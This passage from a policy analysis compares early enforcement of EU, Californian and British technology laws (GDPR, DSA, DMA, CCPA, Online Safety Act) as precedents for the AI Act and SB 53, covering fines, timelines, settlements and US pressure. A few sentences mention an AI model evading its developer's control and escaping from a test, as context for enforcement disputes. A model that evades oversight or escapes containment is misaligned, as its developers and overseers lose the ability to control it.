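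Websites' handling of people's data changed less. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked the outside technology companies, such as advertisers and analytics services, that more than 27,000 leading websites shared data with. A week after the GDPR took effect, the number per site had fallen by 15% for EU users. By the end of 2018 it was back to its earlier level. Websites apparently cut back while they were unsure what would happen and resumed sharing when nothing happened, although the growth of online advertising may explain some of the rebound.

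Two years later, compliance was still poor. *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens et al., 2020) examined 680 British websites that used one of the five most popular consent tools. Only 11.8% met three minimal conditions: consent had to be explicit, refusing had to be as easy as accepting, and no boxes could be ticked in advance. *Before and after GDPR* (Kollnig et al., 2021) compared nearly a million Android apps from 2017 with a similar number from 2020 and found little change in how many contained third-party trackers.

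These results fit the idea that companies stopped worrying once they saw few sanctions, but none of the studies can prove it, because there was no comparable case with faster regulators. Much of the behaviour also fell under the separate rules on devices and cookies, which national authorities could have enforced without going through the Irish regulator. The studies also can't show what happened inside companies, since outsiders can count trackers but not the risky projects that lawyers stopped. Many companies hired privacy staff and began to record what data they held.

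### The new procedural rules

The EU has since tried to speed up cross-border cases through Regulation (EU) 2025/2518, a procedural regulation that became law at the end of 2025 and will apply from 2 April 2027. It leaves the one-stop shop in place, so Ireland keeps its cases.

The main change is that a lead authority will normally have 15 months to investigate and prepare a draft decision, with up to 12 more for the most complex cases. Straightforward cases can follow a simpler procedure with a 12-month limit. The lead authority must also send the other authorities an early summary of the main issues, so that they can disagree about the scope of a case before two years of work have gone into it. The regulation sets common rules on which complaints an authority must accept, when companies and complainants can comment, and how an authority can close a case early if the company has fixed the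 problem.

The deadline rightly covers the stage before the draft decision, where most of the delay occurred, but it is generous. With the extension, an authority has 27 months, which is longer than Ireland took to draft its decisions on Twitter (about 16 months), WhatsApp (24) and Meta (23). The deadline would mainly affect cases like the one on Google's location data, which took more than six years in total.

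The regulation also doesn't change what happens after a decision. Under Irish national law, companies don't have to pay a fine until a court confirms it, so an appeal will still postpone payment until the courts rule.

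## The Commission's first decisions on online platforms

The European Commission also enforces two newer technology laws itself, without relying on regulators in Dublin. The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce the risks their services create, such as scams and the sale of dangerous toys. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) bars "gatekeepers", companies that control important routes to customers such as app stores and search engines, from using that position against other businesses. These laws are the closest precedents for the AI Act, because the same institution investigates the company, decides the case and sets the fine.

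This table lists the main fines up to late July 2026, with months rounded to the nearest whole number.

| Decision | Company | Law | Fine | Months since duties began | Months of formal proceedings | Share of legal maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Apple | DMA | €500 million | 14 | 13 | 1.5% |
| April 2025 | Meta | DMA | €200 million | 14 | 13 | 1.4% |
| December 2025 | X | DSA | €120 million | 27 | 24 | unknown |
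| May 2026 | Temu | DSA | €200 million | 20 | 19 | about 7% |
| July 2026 | AliExpress | DSA | €550 million | 35 | 28 | about 8% |
| July 2026 | Google | DMA | €460 million and €430 million | 29 | 28 | 1.3% and 1.2% |

The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide annual turnover under the DSA and normally 10% under the DMA. The last column is based on the revenue of the whole corporate group: 2024 for Apple, Meta and Temu's owner PDD, the year to March 2025 for AliExpress's owner Alibaba, and 2025 for Google's owner Alphabet. The figures for Temu and AliExpress are rough because their owners' revenue had probably grown by the time of the fines.

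The Commission was faster than Ireland, which took more than 28 months to decide every large technology case described above except Twitter's. But the Commission's fines were far below the maximum. At the same proportions, the hypothetical AI developer with $20 billion in turnover would pay between about $7 million and $46 million, out of a possible $600 million. The earlier guess of a tenth of the maximum was, if anything, too high.

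### The case against X

X, formerly Twitter, had to comply with the DSA from late August 2023, four months after the European Commission designated it as a very large platform. According to the Commission's list of its DSA actions, the Commission sent X a request for information on 12 October and opened formal proceedings on 18 December, only 67 days later. It sent two more requests in the spring of 2024 and issued preliminary findings on 12 July, less than 11 months after X's new duties began. It took almost 17 more months to reach a decision, fining X €120 million on 5 December 2025.

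Pingen (2026), in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*, describes it as the first such decision under the DSA. The Commission found three breaches:

- **Blue checkmarks.** Twitter had used these to mark accounts whose owners it had verified. X sold them to anyone who paid, which the Commission considered deceptive because it made impersonation and scams easier.
- **The advertising archive.** Large platforms must keep a searchable public record of the advertisements they show. X's was unreliable and lacked important information.
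- **Data for researchers.** X made it too hard for outside researchers to get data that was already public on the platform.

Anyone with an account and enough time could check most of this from outside the company, as French inspectors had done with Google's consent screens. The Commission had also opened the case to find out whether X did enough about illegal content and the manipulation of public debate. The December decision didn't settle those questions, which are harder because they depend on what X knew about its risks and whether its response was reasonable.

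The Commission kept gathering evidence on the open parts of the X case. In January 2025 it ordered X to preserve internal documents, sent a request by formal decision and asked for access to some of the platform's technical interfaces. In January 2026 it began a further investigation into X's recommender systems, which choose the posts people see, and into Grok, the chatbot that X's owner xAI had built into the platform. By late July 2026, almost three years after X's duties began, the Commission's list showed no decision on any of these points. Under the AI Act, the closest equivalent to the checkmark case would be a developer's failure to publish a summary of its training data, while a dispute over loss of control would be more like the part of the X case that is still open.

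X doesn't publish its turnover, so outsiders can't tell how close the fine came to the legal maximum of 6% of turnover. For a €120 million fine to stay within that limit, the Commission must have counted at least €2 billion. If the right figure was €2.5 billion, the fine was 80% of the maximum, but if the Commission included Elon Musk's other companies, it was a much smaller share. Who is liable may also be in dispute. *X challenges €120m Digital Services Act fine at EU court* (Brandstätter and Crofts, 2026) reports that Musk and X.AI Holdings each brought a case, and the companies that run the platform brought a third.

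### When a risk assessment is not good enough

The next two DSA fines, against the Chinese-owned online marketplaces Temu and AliExpress, are more relevant to AI developers. The Commission fined Temu for assessing its risks badly, and Article 55 of the AI Act also requires risk assessments.

Temu's 2024 risk assessment relied on general information about online shopping instead of evidence about Temu. The company also did not properly examine whether its recommendations and paid influencers helped dangerous products spread. The European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) quotes Virkkunen as saying that risk assessments "are not box‐ticking exercises". To show that Temu had underestimated the danger, the Commission had an independent organisation buy and test products from the site. A very high percentage of the chargers failed basic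 safety tests, and many baby toys contained too much of a harmful chemical or had parts that could suffocate a child.

The AI Office could use the same method by running its own tests on a model and comparing the results with the developer's account. A laboratory can establish in an afternoon that a charger is dangerous, and there are agreed standards for chargers, but there is no comparable test for whether a model would evade its developer's control.

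In AliExpress's case, the Commission looked at how the company reduced its risks as well as how it assessed them. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *European Commission fines AliExpress a record €550 million* (2026), the Commission examined staffing levels, the systems that detect illegal goods, action against traders, and how the site recommends and advertises products. This wider case took nine months longer than Temu's and ended in a fine almost three times as large.

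Meta's case has taken longer still. The Commission opened proceedings over Facebook and Instagram in April 2024. It issued preliminary findings in October 2025, April 2026 and July 2026, the last objecting to features it considers addictive, such as infinite scroll and autoplay. On 3 December 2026 it added a fourth set, on scam advertisements. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) criticises Meta for identifying the danger from scams but leaving it largely unchanged through four annual risk assessments.

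### Apple, Meta and Google under the DMA

The DMA's main duties began on 7 March 2024, and the Commission opened investigations into Apple, Meta and Google 18 days later. It could move that fast because the companies had just published their compliance plans, which it considered plainly inadequate.

The Commission decided the Apple and Meta cases on 23 April 2025. Apple had stopped app developers from freely telling customers about cheaper offers outside its App Store. Meta had made Facebook and Instagram users choose between paying for a subscription and letting it combine their personal data for advertising. The DMA entitles users to a version that uses less of their data, according to the European Commission's *Commission finds Apple and Meta in breach of the Digital Markets Act* (2025). Meta's fine covered only about eight months because it had changed its advertising model in November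 2024. The campaign group EDRi welcomed the decisions in *Commission slams Apple and Meta for breaching the Digital Markets Act* (2025), but doubted that such low fines would change either company's behaviour.

The Google investigation started on the same day but took 15 months longer. On 23 July 2026 the Commission fined Google €460 million for favouring its own services in search results and €430 million for restricting app developers much as Apple had. It did not decide how the rule on search results applies to Google's AI-written answers. The European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026) notes only that Google has made proposals and that talks will continue. Tech Policy Press' *The high stakes behind the EU's €890m Google DMA fine* reports that the Initiative for Neutral Search warned that Google's changes must be structural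 and cover those answers.

In both the X and Google cases, the Commission fined the company for practices it could already prove and left the newer or more difficult ones for later. This lets it reach a decision sooner, but the first decision under a new law may then reveal little about how the Commission will treat the problems people worry about most.

### How often a request leads to a fine

By 24 July 2026 the Commission had sent DSA requests for information about 23 services, opened proceedings against 11 of them and fined three. A request alone is therefore not a good reason to expect a fine.

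However, the type of request seems to matter. The European Commission's *Commission sends requests for information to 17 Very Large Online Platforms* (2024) describes a request about data for researchers that went to 17 services on the same day. Of these, the Commission later opened proceedings against five and had fined only AliExpress. The other 12 faced no proceedings. The remaining six services on the Commission's list, including X and Temu, received only more targeted requests, and all six faced proceedings.

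Six cases are too few to establish a rule. The mass request left out X because the Commission had already opened a case against it, and left out the other five because they were not yet subject to the duties. Targeted requests also don't always lead to proceedings. YouTube has received five requests since 2023 and has faced no proceedings. Still, the AI Office's August letters to more than 30 companies look more like the mass request of January 2024, and its later questions to OpenAI and Anthropic look more like the targeted requests.

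Requests can also lead a company to change its practices without any proceedings. In March 2024 the Commission asked LinkedIn about advertisements that might use sensitive personal data. In June LinkedIn announced that it would stop letting advertisers target people by the groups they had joined, and the list shows no further action.

A company that hears nothing for a long time after a request from the Commission may still face proceedings. The Commission took two months to go from a first request to proceedings against X and about four months with Temu, TikTok and AliExpress, but almost 20 months with the clothing retailer Shein and more than 28 with Snapchat.

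### Commitments that avoided a fine

Some companies avoided a fine by promising to change, and TikTok did so twice. In April 2024 it launched TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded people for watching videos, in France and Spain. The Commission opened proceedings on 22 April and announced that it intended to suspend the rewards while it investigated. TikTok suspended them itself two days later, and in August it made a binding commitment to withdraw them from the EU. The case took 105 days, less time than any case that ended in a fine.

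In the second case, the Commission objected to TikTok's advertising archive, and TikTok offered to fix it. The Commission accepted the offer on 5 December 2025, the same day it fined X partly for the same kind of failure. TikTok made its offer after the preliminary findings, so a company can apparently wait to see the Commission's case before deciding whether to settle. This reduces the incentive to comply from the start.

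A commitment protects a company only on the points it covers. In June 2025 the Commission accepted AliExpress's commitments on matters such as advertising and recommendations, and made them binding. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission accepts commitments offered by AliExpress under the Digital Services Act* records that the Commission issued preliminary findings the same day on illegal products, a problem AliExpress had not resolved. Thirteen months later the Commission fined the company over that problem. AliExpress has reportedly said it will appeal, partly because it thinks the fine ignores its voluntary improvements.

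Google's offers had a similar result. By July 2026 it had begun testing new search pages and had changed its terms for app developers. The Commission praised both changes but still fined Google for its earlier conduct. The changes may have protected Google from further penalties, since The Straits Times' *Google hit with $1.3 billion EU fine* (2026) judged more fines unlikely.

### What companies did after a fine

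Most fined companies have changed their practices, though often late and only partly. Apple announced new App Store terms in June 2025, on the day of its compliance deadline. In December 2025 Meta promised to offer users an option with less personalised advertising from January 2026.

The main reason was probably the threat of daily penalties rather than the original fines. A company that ignores a DMA decision can face penalties of up to 5% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day it fails to comply. For Apple, that would have been up to about $54 million a day, enough to exceed the original fine in 11 days. The AI Act's article on fines for general-purpose models provides for no daily penalty. If a developer ignored a corrective measure, the Commission would have to impose a second fine or restrict the model.

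X agreed to improve its advertising archive, give eligible researchers free access to public data and stop banning them from collecting it automatically. An outside auditor will check the results. The national regulators who sit on the European Board for Digital Services judged the plan insufficient, mainly because of how X proposed to audit it. The Commission accepted it in July 2026 after clarifying several points, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). X then had six months to carry it out. That period was still running in December, more than three years after X's duties began, so it was too early to say whether the plan had fixed the first breaches.

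Temu's plan came sooner. On 26 October 2026, five months after the fine, the Commission accepted five measures, including a risk assessment specific to Temu and reliable ways to measure whether its safeguards work. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026) reports that the company has four months to produce an interim assessment.

A company can't put off paying a Commission fine as easily as one imposed in Ireland. If it appeals to the EU's courts, it normally has to pay provisionally or provide a bank guarantee. How soon a fine costs an AI developer money will therefore depend more on the length of the investigation than on the length of the appeal.

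The courts have so far decided preliminary matters. In 2025 the General Court rejected challenges from Zalando and Amazon to their designation as very large platforms. It also sided with Meta and TikTok that year over the fees they pay for supervision, because the Commission had set out how it calculated them in the wrong kind of legal act. Apple challenged its DMA fine in July 2025. X's case reached the court in February 2026 and was still undecided in late September 2026.

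### Pressure from the United States

The US government has responded to the fines with trade threats, visa bans and a court filing. President Trump had threatened tariffs over European digital rules before the first DMA decisions, and the threats became more specific after the X fine. On 16 December 2025 the US trade representative said that the US could impose fees or restrictions on European service companies, and named the French AI developer Mistral among the possible targets.

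A week later the State Department barred five Europeans from the United States, accusing them of pressing American platforms to censor speech. They included Thierry Breton, the commissioner who had overseen the start of the DSA, and Imran Ahmed, who runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that supports strict enforcement. In January 2026 Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee called the X fine disproportionate and a pretext for punishing free debate, according to Brussels Signal's *US Republicans slam EC and censorious online law after X fine* (2026).

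In September the Justice Department asked to support X in court. Regnier replied for the Commission that making such laws is the EU's "sovereign right" and that "nothing will change because of a DSA case" (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*).

Critics suspect that the pressure has already made the Commission slower and more lenient, and there is some evidence of delay. In September 2025 the press reported that the Commission had held back a fine on Google under older competition law after the trade commissioner objected. It announced the €2.95 billion fine a few days later. The long gap in the X case also spans Trump's election and the trade negotiations of 2025, and the Google DMA case continued through much of the same period. The Commission fined Temu only ten months after the preliminary findings, compared with 17 months for X and 16 for Google.

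But the delays may have other explanations. A new Commission took office in December 2024, in the middle of the X case, and Google was negotiating changes to its products. Cases against Chinese-owned companies have also been slow. AliExpress's proceedings lasted longer than X's, and TikTok had received four sets of preliminary findings by July 2026 without a fine.

The timing of the decisions is the best evidence that Washington cannot stop them. The Commission fined Apple and Meta within weeks of Trump's sweeping April 2025 tariff announcement. Euronews' *Brussels slaps €890m fine on Google despite looming new US tariffs* (2026) reports that the Commission fined Google while Washington was preparing new tariffs to replace expiring ones. The Commission could easily have waited if it had wanted to avoid a confrontation.

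The amounts are harder to interpret. Relative to revenue, Temu and AliExpress paid about three times as much as Apple and Meta, which could mean that the Commission went easier on American companies or that it considers dangerous baby toys worse than restrictive terms for app developers. But X, the company with the closest political connections, may have received the heaviest fine relative to its revenue. The pressure could have lowered some fines, but the comparison can't prove it, because the Commission has not yet fined an American and a Chinese company for the same breach.

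American AI developers could also use the Justice Department's legal argument, which may matter more than the tariffs. The department accuses the Commission of trying to regulate companies "not present or operating within its jurisdiction". That is hard to argue for X, which has about 115 million monthly users in the EU, but it would be easier to argue for a developer whose model escaped from a test in California before anyone in Europe could use it.

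## California's first privacy cases

California's attorney general has had to enforce a new technology law from scratch before. The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) gives residents the right to know what personal information a business collects about them, to have it deleted, and to stop the business from selling it. The Legislature passed it in June 2018, three months after the public learned that the data-mining firm Cambridge Analytica had misused the personal data of tens of millions of people. Businesses had to comply from 1 January 2020, and the attorney general could sue violators from 1 July 2020.

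The first public penalty came almost 26 months later. Until then, the attorney general was the only public enforcer, as he is under SB 53, and the penalties also looked small, at up to $2,500 per violation or $7,500 if intentional. Those two years are therefore the nearest precedent for SB 53, except that privacy law then let companies fix a violation before they could be penalized.

### Thirty days to fix a breach

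Before seeking penalties, the attorney general had to notify a company of the alleged violation and wait 30 days. Cooley's *Takeaways from the California Attorney General’s First Year CCPA Enforcement Update* quotes the clause, which put a business in violation only "if it fails to cure" the problem in that time. A company that met the deadline could not be penalized.

The office sent its first notices on the day its powers began, when Xavier Becerra, now the governor-elect, was attorney general. A year later his successor, Rob Bonta, announced that 75% of the companies notified had fixed the problem within 30 days, according to the law firm Mintz (2021). The other 25% were still within their 30 days or under investigation. Compliance Week noted that the state had not publicly announced any fines.

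The 75% figure is weak evidence of how many Californian businesses were obeying the law, because the office chose which companies to notify and judged whether they had complied. The case summaries it published are more informative. Reflectiz's *CCPA Enforcement Case Examples* reproduces 27 of them, without company names. Most of the companies rewrote a privacy policy, added a missing link or repaired a broken request form. A few made bigger changes. One social media company that advertised itself as pro-privacy removed every outside tracker from its app and website, and the maker of a mobile game removed advertising software that had been sharing teenagers' data. A classified-ads site needed a second notice because its new policy had too much jargon for an ordinary person to understand. Kelley Drye's *CCPA Update* reviewed the examples the office had made public at the time, and in all of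 them the company fixed the problem and paid nothing.

The attorney general had no power to penalise a breach that a company had cured, so this leniency was the Legislature's choice rather than his. A fix within 30 days was also probably better for the people whose data was involved than a lawsuit lasting years. Other companies could learn from the published summaries what the office expected of them, which they could not do from Ireland's private settlements.

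But the cure period did very little to deter companies that had not yet received a notice. In the expected-sanction formula, *S* was zero for a first breach that a company could fix within a month. The company could sell people's data until a notice arrived, then stop and keep the money. It also avoided embarrassment because it remained anonymous.

The office did make waiting riskier by suggesting that an email from a consumer might start the 30 days. In one of its examples, it treated a consumer group's published report as notice to a data broker, a company that trades in personal information. A company that ignored such a warning might have used up its 30 days before the attorney general wrote.

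### Why Sephora came first

In June 2021 the office checked whether large retailers' websites obeyed the Global Privacy Control, a browser signal that tells every site a person visits not to sell their data. Haynes Boone's *California Attorney General Announces First Enforcement Action Under CCPA* describes how this check led the office to look more closely at Sephora, the cosmetics chain. The office notified Sephora of several alleged breaches, which the company allegedly failed to fix within 30 days. Sephora settled on 24 August 2022 for $1.2 million and agreed to change its practices.

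Sephora had let other companies put trackers on its website. Those companies could see whether a shopper used a MacBook or a Dell, which eyeliner or prenatal vitamins she put in her basket, and her exact location. In return, Sephora could target its customers better. The California Attorney General considered this exchange a sale of personal information. Sephora had not told customers that it sold their data, and it ignored the browser signal they could use to opt out.

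The Sephora case seems to have come first mainly because Sephora, unlike most companies, didn't fix the problem after a notice. Bonta's announcement did not claim that it was the worst offender. The case was also a good one for the state to start with, because anyone with the right browser setting could test the website from outside. Many retailers used similar trackers, so a whole industry could learn from one settlement how the state interpreted the word "sale". According to Courthouse News, Bonta's office also sent cure letters to more than 100 other businesses.

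Bonta told reporters that "the kid gloves are coming off", according to the International Business Times. The right to cure expired on 1 January 2023. More than a year later, Ropes & Gray's *California Court of Appeal Restores CPPA Authority to Enforce Privacy Regulations* (2024) still cited Sephora as its example of a settlement with the attorney general.

### A second enforcer and its delayed rules

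By then the state had a second privacy enforcer. In November 2020 voters had approved Proposition 24, which strengthened the CCPA and created the California Privacy Protection Agency. The agency can write regulations, investigate companies and impose fines itself. It can give a company time to fix a violation, but it doesn't have to.

The agency was supposed to finish its regulations by 1 July 2022 and begin enforcing the new provisions a year later. Its rules came nine months late and covered only 12 of the 15 required subjects. The missing three were cybersecurity audits, risk assessments and automated decision-making, the subjects closest to what today's AI laws cover.

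The California Chamber of Commerce sued the day after the state approved the rules, seeking a full year between the rules' completion and any enforcement. It argued that it was unfair to enforce a law against businesses that "don't even know what the rules are yet". In June 2023 a judge partly agreed and postponed enforcement of the new rules until 29 March 2024. The California Court of Appeal reversed that order on 9 February 2024 in *California Privacy Protection Agency v. Superior Court*, because nothing in Proposition 24 clearly required a one-year gap.

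The agency won the appeal, but it took so long that the agency gained only seven weeks. The lawsuit doesn't fully explain the lack of fines, because the trial judge had left the older privacy regulations in force, and Ropes & Gray noted that the agency had been investigating companies without penalising any.

The agency's first settlements came in November 2024, four years after the vote, and were with data brokers that had failed to register with the state, according to Stradley Ronon's *The California Privacy Protection Agency Has Thoughts About Your Website*. Failure to register is about the easiest breach for a regulator to prove. The first case about how a large company treated consumers' rights came in March 2025, against Honda.

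SB 53 is less exposed to this kind of delay because its duties don't depend on an agency finishing a set of regulations.

### Honda and the counting of violations

The agency had announced a review of carmakers' data practices in July 2023. It alleged that Honda demanded too much personal information from people who only wanted to opt out of the sale of their data, and that Honda's online privacy tool didn't present the choices equally. It also alleged that Honda made it hard for people to appoint someone to act for them, and shared data with advertising companies without producing contracts with the required protections. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Honda Settles With CPPA Over Privacy Violations* (2025) gives the fine as $632,500.

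Most of Honda's settlement, $382,500, was for violating the rights of 153 consumers, at $2,500 each, according to Kelley Drye's *CPPA Drives Home Enforcement Priorities in CCPA Settlement with Honda*. The agency charged the maximum for an unintentional violation but counted few of them. If it had been able to count 100,000 visitors to Honda's website in the same way, the maximum would have been $250 million.

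A court could not easily use this method for SB 53, because when a developer skips a promised safety test, there is no equivalent of the 153 people whose requests were mishandled. The court would have to count something else, and the privacy cases offer little help in choosing what to count.

### The larger penalties of 2025 and 2026

Both enforcers became busier after Honda. These are the main penalties, by date of decision or announcement:

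| Date | Enforcer | Company | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Privacy agency | Honda | $632,500 |
| July 2025 | Attorney general | Healthline | $1.55 million |
| September 2025 | Privacy agency | Tractor Supply | $1.35 million |
| February 2026 | Attorney general | Disney | $2.75 million |
| February 2026 | Privacy agency | PlayOn Sports | $1.1 million |
| May 2026 | Attorney general and four district attorneys | General Motors | $12.75 million |
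| October 2026 | Attorney general | Lyft | $1.8 million |
| November 2026 | Privacy agency | FedEx | $2.975 million |
| November 2026 | Privacy agency | Hertz | $1.55 million |

Many of these cases concern the same right that Sephora ignored. Duball reports in *California's attorney general issues largest CCPA fine to date* that Disney's opt-outs didn't work across all its streaming services, a problem the state found through a 2024 sweep. Lyft's app had no way to opt out, according to the California Attorney General's *Privacy Rights Can’t Be Left in the Rearview* (2026). The California Privacy Protection Agency alleges in *Federal Express to Change Practices and Pay Close to $3 Million Fine* (2026) that FedEx ignored the browser signal and falsely stated that it didn't sell or share personal information. Regulators can check most of this from outside the company, so the cases are relatively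 cheap to bring.

The General Motors case is more relevant to AI developers. According to the California Attorney General's *When It Comes to Data Privacy* (2026), the company sold the location and driving data of hundreds of thousands of Californians to two data brokers between 2020 and 2024. Its privacy policy said it did not do this, and its compliance programme required it to tell customers which parties might receive their data. The state penalised the company partly for making false public statements, and used its internal rules as evidence. SB 53 is meant to allow the same kind of case against AI developers.

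The data brokers wanted to help insurers set prices, but California doesn't allow insurers to use driving data for that. The investigation found that the sales had not raised Californian drivers' premiums. The attorney general still secured the largest CCPA penalty until then, so he is evidently willing to pursue a company over a broken promise that cost its customers no money.

General Motors reportedly earned about $20 million from the sales nationwide. If about 12% of that came from Californians' data, matching their share of the US population, the company made about $2.4 million from it and agreed to pay about five times as much. Ignoring delay and legal costs, that would deter a company that thought it had a better than one-in-five chance of being caught and punished. General Motors may have thought the risk was lower. The state's investigation followed a New York Times report, although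 the privacy agency was already looking into carmakers.

These penalties are small for companies of this size. Disney's was about 0.003% of its annual revenue and General Motors' about 0.007%. At the same proportions, the hypothetical AI developer with $20 billion in revenue would pay roughly $600,000 to $1.4 million, which is close to SB 53's maximum for a single violation.

The orders that came with the penalties may have cost some companies more. General Motors agreed not to sell driving data to consumer reporting agencies, including the two brokers, for five years. The clothing retailer Filson persuaded the privacy agency that it couldn't afford a multimillion-dollar fine, and paid $217,987. But the agency also ordered it to stop sharing data from customers' devices with advertising companies until it could certify that it complied, as the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Vehicle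 Rental Services Company Hertz to Pay $1.55 Million CCPA Fine* (2026) describes.

The attorney general's first eight privacy cases, from Sephora to General Motors, all ended in settlements. The privacy agency's decisions against Honda, FedEx and Hertz also adopted terms that the companies had accepted. Settlements are faster than trials, but they don't test the state's reading of the law. Sephora paid $1.2 million but still said its practices were "already in compliance". If OpenAI settled a dispute over its safety framework in the same way, other developers would learn how much it paid, but not necessarily whose reading of the law was right.

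The General Motors and Lyft settlements also make California's lawsuit against OpenAI look more unusual. In both settlements, Bonta used the CCPA together with the Unfair Competition Law, but he left SB 53 off the front page of the OpenAI complaint. His office is clearly willing to combine a new technology law with an old one, so it probably had doubts about SB 53 itself, or at least about whether it applied to the break-in.

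### No cure period and no agency

SB 53 has no cure period, so the attorney general can sue over a first breach without warning. This makes sense for a safety law because a developer that released a model without a promised pre-release test can't fix the breach by running the test later, whereas a retailer can quickly add a missing link to its website.

However, a formal notice would have been useful in February, after the Midas Project's first accusation. Under the old privacy procedure, the attorney general could have given OpenAI 30 days to add the disputed safeguards or explain why it didn't need them. His office would then have had to decide whether to accept the explanation, whereas under SB 53 it can stay silent.

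The attorney general can also still let a developer fix a breach privately. That would be forbearance in the full sense, because SB 53 would allow him to sue. It would also be less visible than the privacy cures were. He could publish anonymous examples, but there are so few large frontier developers that readers would quickly guess the names.

SB 53's greater weakness is probably that it has no dedicated agency with the power to fine. The attorney general has to fit enforcing it around all the office's other work, whereas the privacy agency works only on privacy. By November 2026, the agency had brought 17 actions against data brokers, in addition to its cases against better-known companies, and its own technologists had helped investigate FedEx and Hertz.

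Creating an AI agency would not help soon. If the Legislature set one up in 2027 and it took as long as the privacy agency did, it would reach its first settlement in 2031. The attorney general has also become more active without being replaced by an agency. Seven of his first eight privacy settlements came after the cure period ended. He has far fewer companies to watch under SB 53 than under the CCPA. The CCPA covers any business with more than about $25 million in annual revenue that collects Californians' data, so his office had to pick examples from thousands of companies. In a few weeks, his office could read every safety framework that SB 53 requires.

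## The opening years of Ofcom's online safety regime and the US audit regulator

California's privacy regulators could expect companies like Honda and Disney to pay their fines because those companies do a lot of business in the state. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, chose a harder first target under its new online safety law. In October 2025, seven months after it gained the power to enforce the law, it fined 4chan, an American message board known for extreme content, which refused to pay. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which supervises the auditors of companies listed in the United States, moved much more slowly. It did not fine a Big Four accounting firm until more than five years after Congress created it.

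### The fines against 4chan

The UK's Online Safety Act covers more than 100,000 companies, according to Ofcom's *Our approach to online safety supervision and compliance* (2026). They must assess and reduce the risk that people in the UK come across illegal content on their services, and sites that carry pornography must check that visitors are adults. The duties on illegal content took effect on 17 March 2025 and the age checks in July. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

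Ofcom asked 4chan for its assessment of the risks from illegal content and for its worldwide revenue, but 4chan sent neither. On 13 October Ofcom (2025) fined it £20,000, plus £100 a day until it answered, for up to 60 days. Ofcom's *Freedom of Information request* (2026) confirms that the daily penalty reached its maximum of £6,000.

By then 4chan and another American forum, Kiwi Farms, had already sued Ofcom in Washington, DC, on 27 August. They asked the court to declare the Act unenforceable against them (Inside Global Tech, *4chan and Kiwi Farms ask federal US court to declare unenforceability*, 2025) and argued that Ofcom was violating their right to free speech under the US Constitution.

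Ofcom responded with larger fines. It announced three on 19 March 2026: £450,000 for having no age checks, £50,000 for not assessing the risk of illegal content, and £20,000 for terms of service that didn't explain how the site protects people from such content (Ofcom, *4chan fined £450,000 for not protecting children from online pornography*, 2026). 4chan refused to pay these too.

Ofcom's fines suggest that it is cheaper to ignore its information requests than to break the rules the requests are about. 4chan owed £26,000 for withholding its risk assessment and revenue figures, about half of what it later owed for not having a proper assessment. The gap was wider in September 2026, when Ofcom (2026) fined a pornography provider £700,000 for lacking age checks and £30,000 for not answering a request. Like the British law, the AI Act has the same maximum fine for both kinds of breach. An AI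 developer with something to hide would therefore look at the fines the AI Office actually imposes for withholding information.

### Whether Ofcom can collect

A US judge dismissed 4chan's suit against Ofcom on 15 September 2026 because foreign governments and their agencies are generally immune from suit in American courts. The judge didn't decide whether the fines violate the Constitution or whether Ofcom could collect them in the United States (Curcio, 2026, *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act*). 4chan has no presence in Britain, so Ofcom would probably have to ask an American court to enforce the fines, and 4chan could raise its free speech argument there.

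The judge also noted that American courts generally decline to enforce foreign judgments that violate the Constitution, and needn't enforce foreign penalties even if they are constitutional. *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case* (Byrne, 2026) treats these remarks as settling the matter. Byrne is 4chan's lawyer, and the remarks don't bind other courts, but Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, wasn't optimistic either. She told a parliamentary committee on 20 October that if foreign courts got in the way, there would come a point when "we have to accept that we won't be able to recover that money".

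Like 4chan, most of the providers Ofcom has fined had not paid when Griffiths (2026), who runs its online safety group, wrote *Online Safety Act*, a letter to the House of Lords. Ofcom had issued 31 fines against 11 providers, totalling more than £7 million. Only two providers had paid, £135,000 between them, or less than 2% of the total. Ireland has collected an even smaller share of its data protection fines, but mainly because large companies with Irish offices are appealing. Most of the providers that owe Ofcom money are small companies abroad with no British assets to seize, and Griffiths wrote that some had set themselves up to avoid enforcement.

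Ofcom can act without help from abroad by asking a British court to order internet providers to block a site, or payment companies and advertisers to withdraw from it. The court must find the order proportionate and necessary to prevent significant harm. That would have been hard to argue in October 2025 over two unanswered letters. This became much easier in March, once Ofcom had found that children could freely reach pornography on 4chan. Yet seven months later, Byrne still described a block as something Ofcom might seek.

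Ofcom also can't get such an order just because a company hasn't paid its fine. If a site ignores the fine and then blocks British visitors, it is no longer breaking its duties, so Ofcom has no ground for an order and little chance of getting the money. Griffiths asked Parliament to close this gap and to let Ofcom act before such a site reopens to British visitors.

So the early fine probably hurt Ofcom's credibility more than it helped, at least among companies with no presence in Britain. They may already have suspected that they could ignore Ofcom, and its chief executive has now said so. A £20,000 fine would have deterred few companies even if 4chan had paid it. The dispute also gave Ofcom's opponents a cause. *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Byrne on two bills before Congress that would let Americans sue foreign regulators over orders like these.

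But Byrne's own figures suggest open defiance is rare. He says Ofcom has sent orders to about 200 American platforms and only four refused, all of them his clients. He doesn't say what the others did, and some may not have replied, but he has no reason to make Ofcom look effective.

The largest AI developers are less able to follow 4chan's example because they have offices and paying customers in Europe, and OpenAI has its headquarters in San Francisco. Regulators would find it harder to enforce the rules against a foreign developer that only publishes its model weights for download.

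### What the smaller services did

A regulator can change how a company behaves even if it never collects the fine. According to a report of Dawes's testimony relayed by Tsai, four of the fined sites had blocked British users and three were running exactly as before. The provider fined in September had introduced age checks by the time Ofcom announced the fine.

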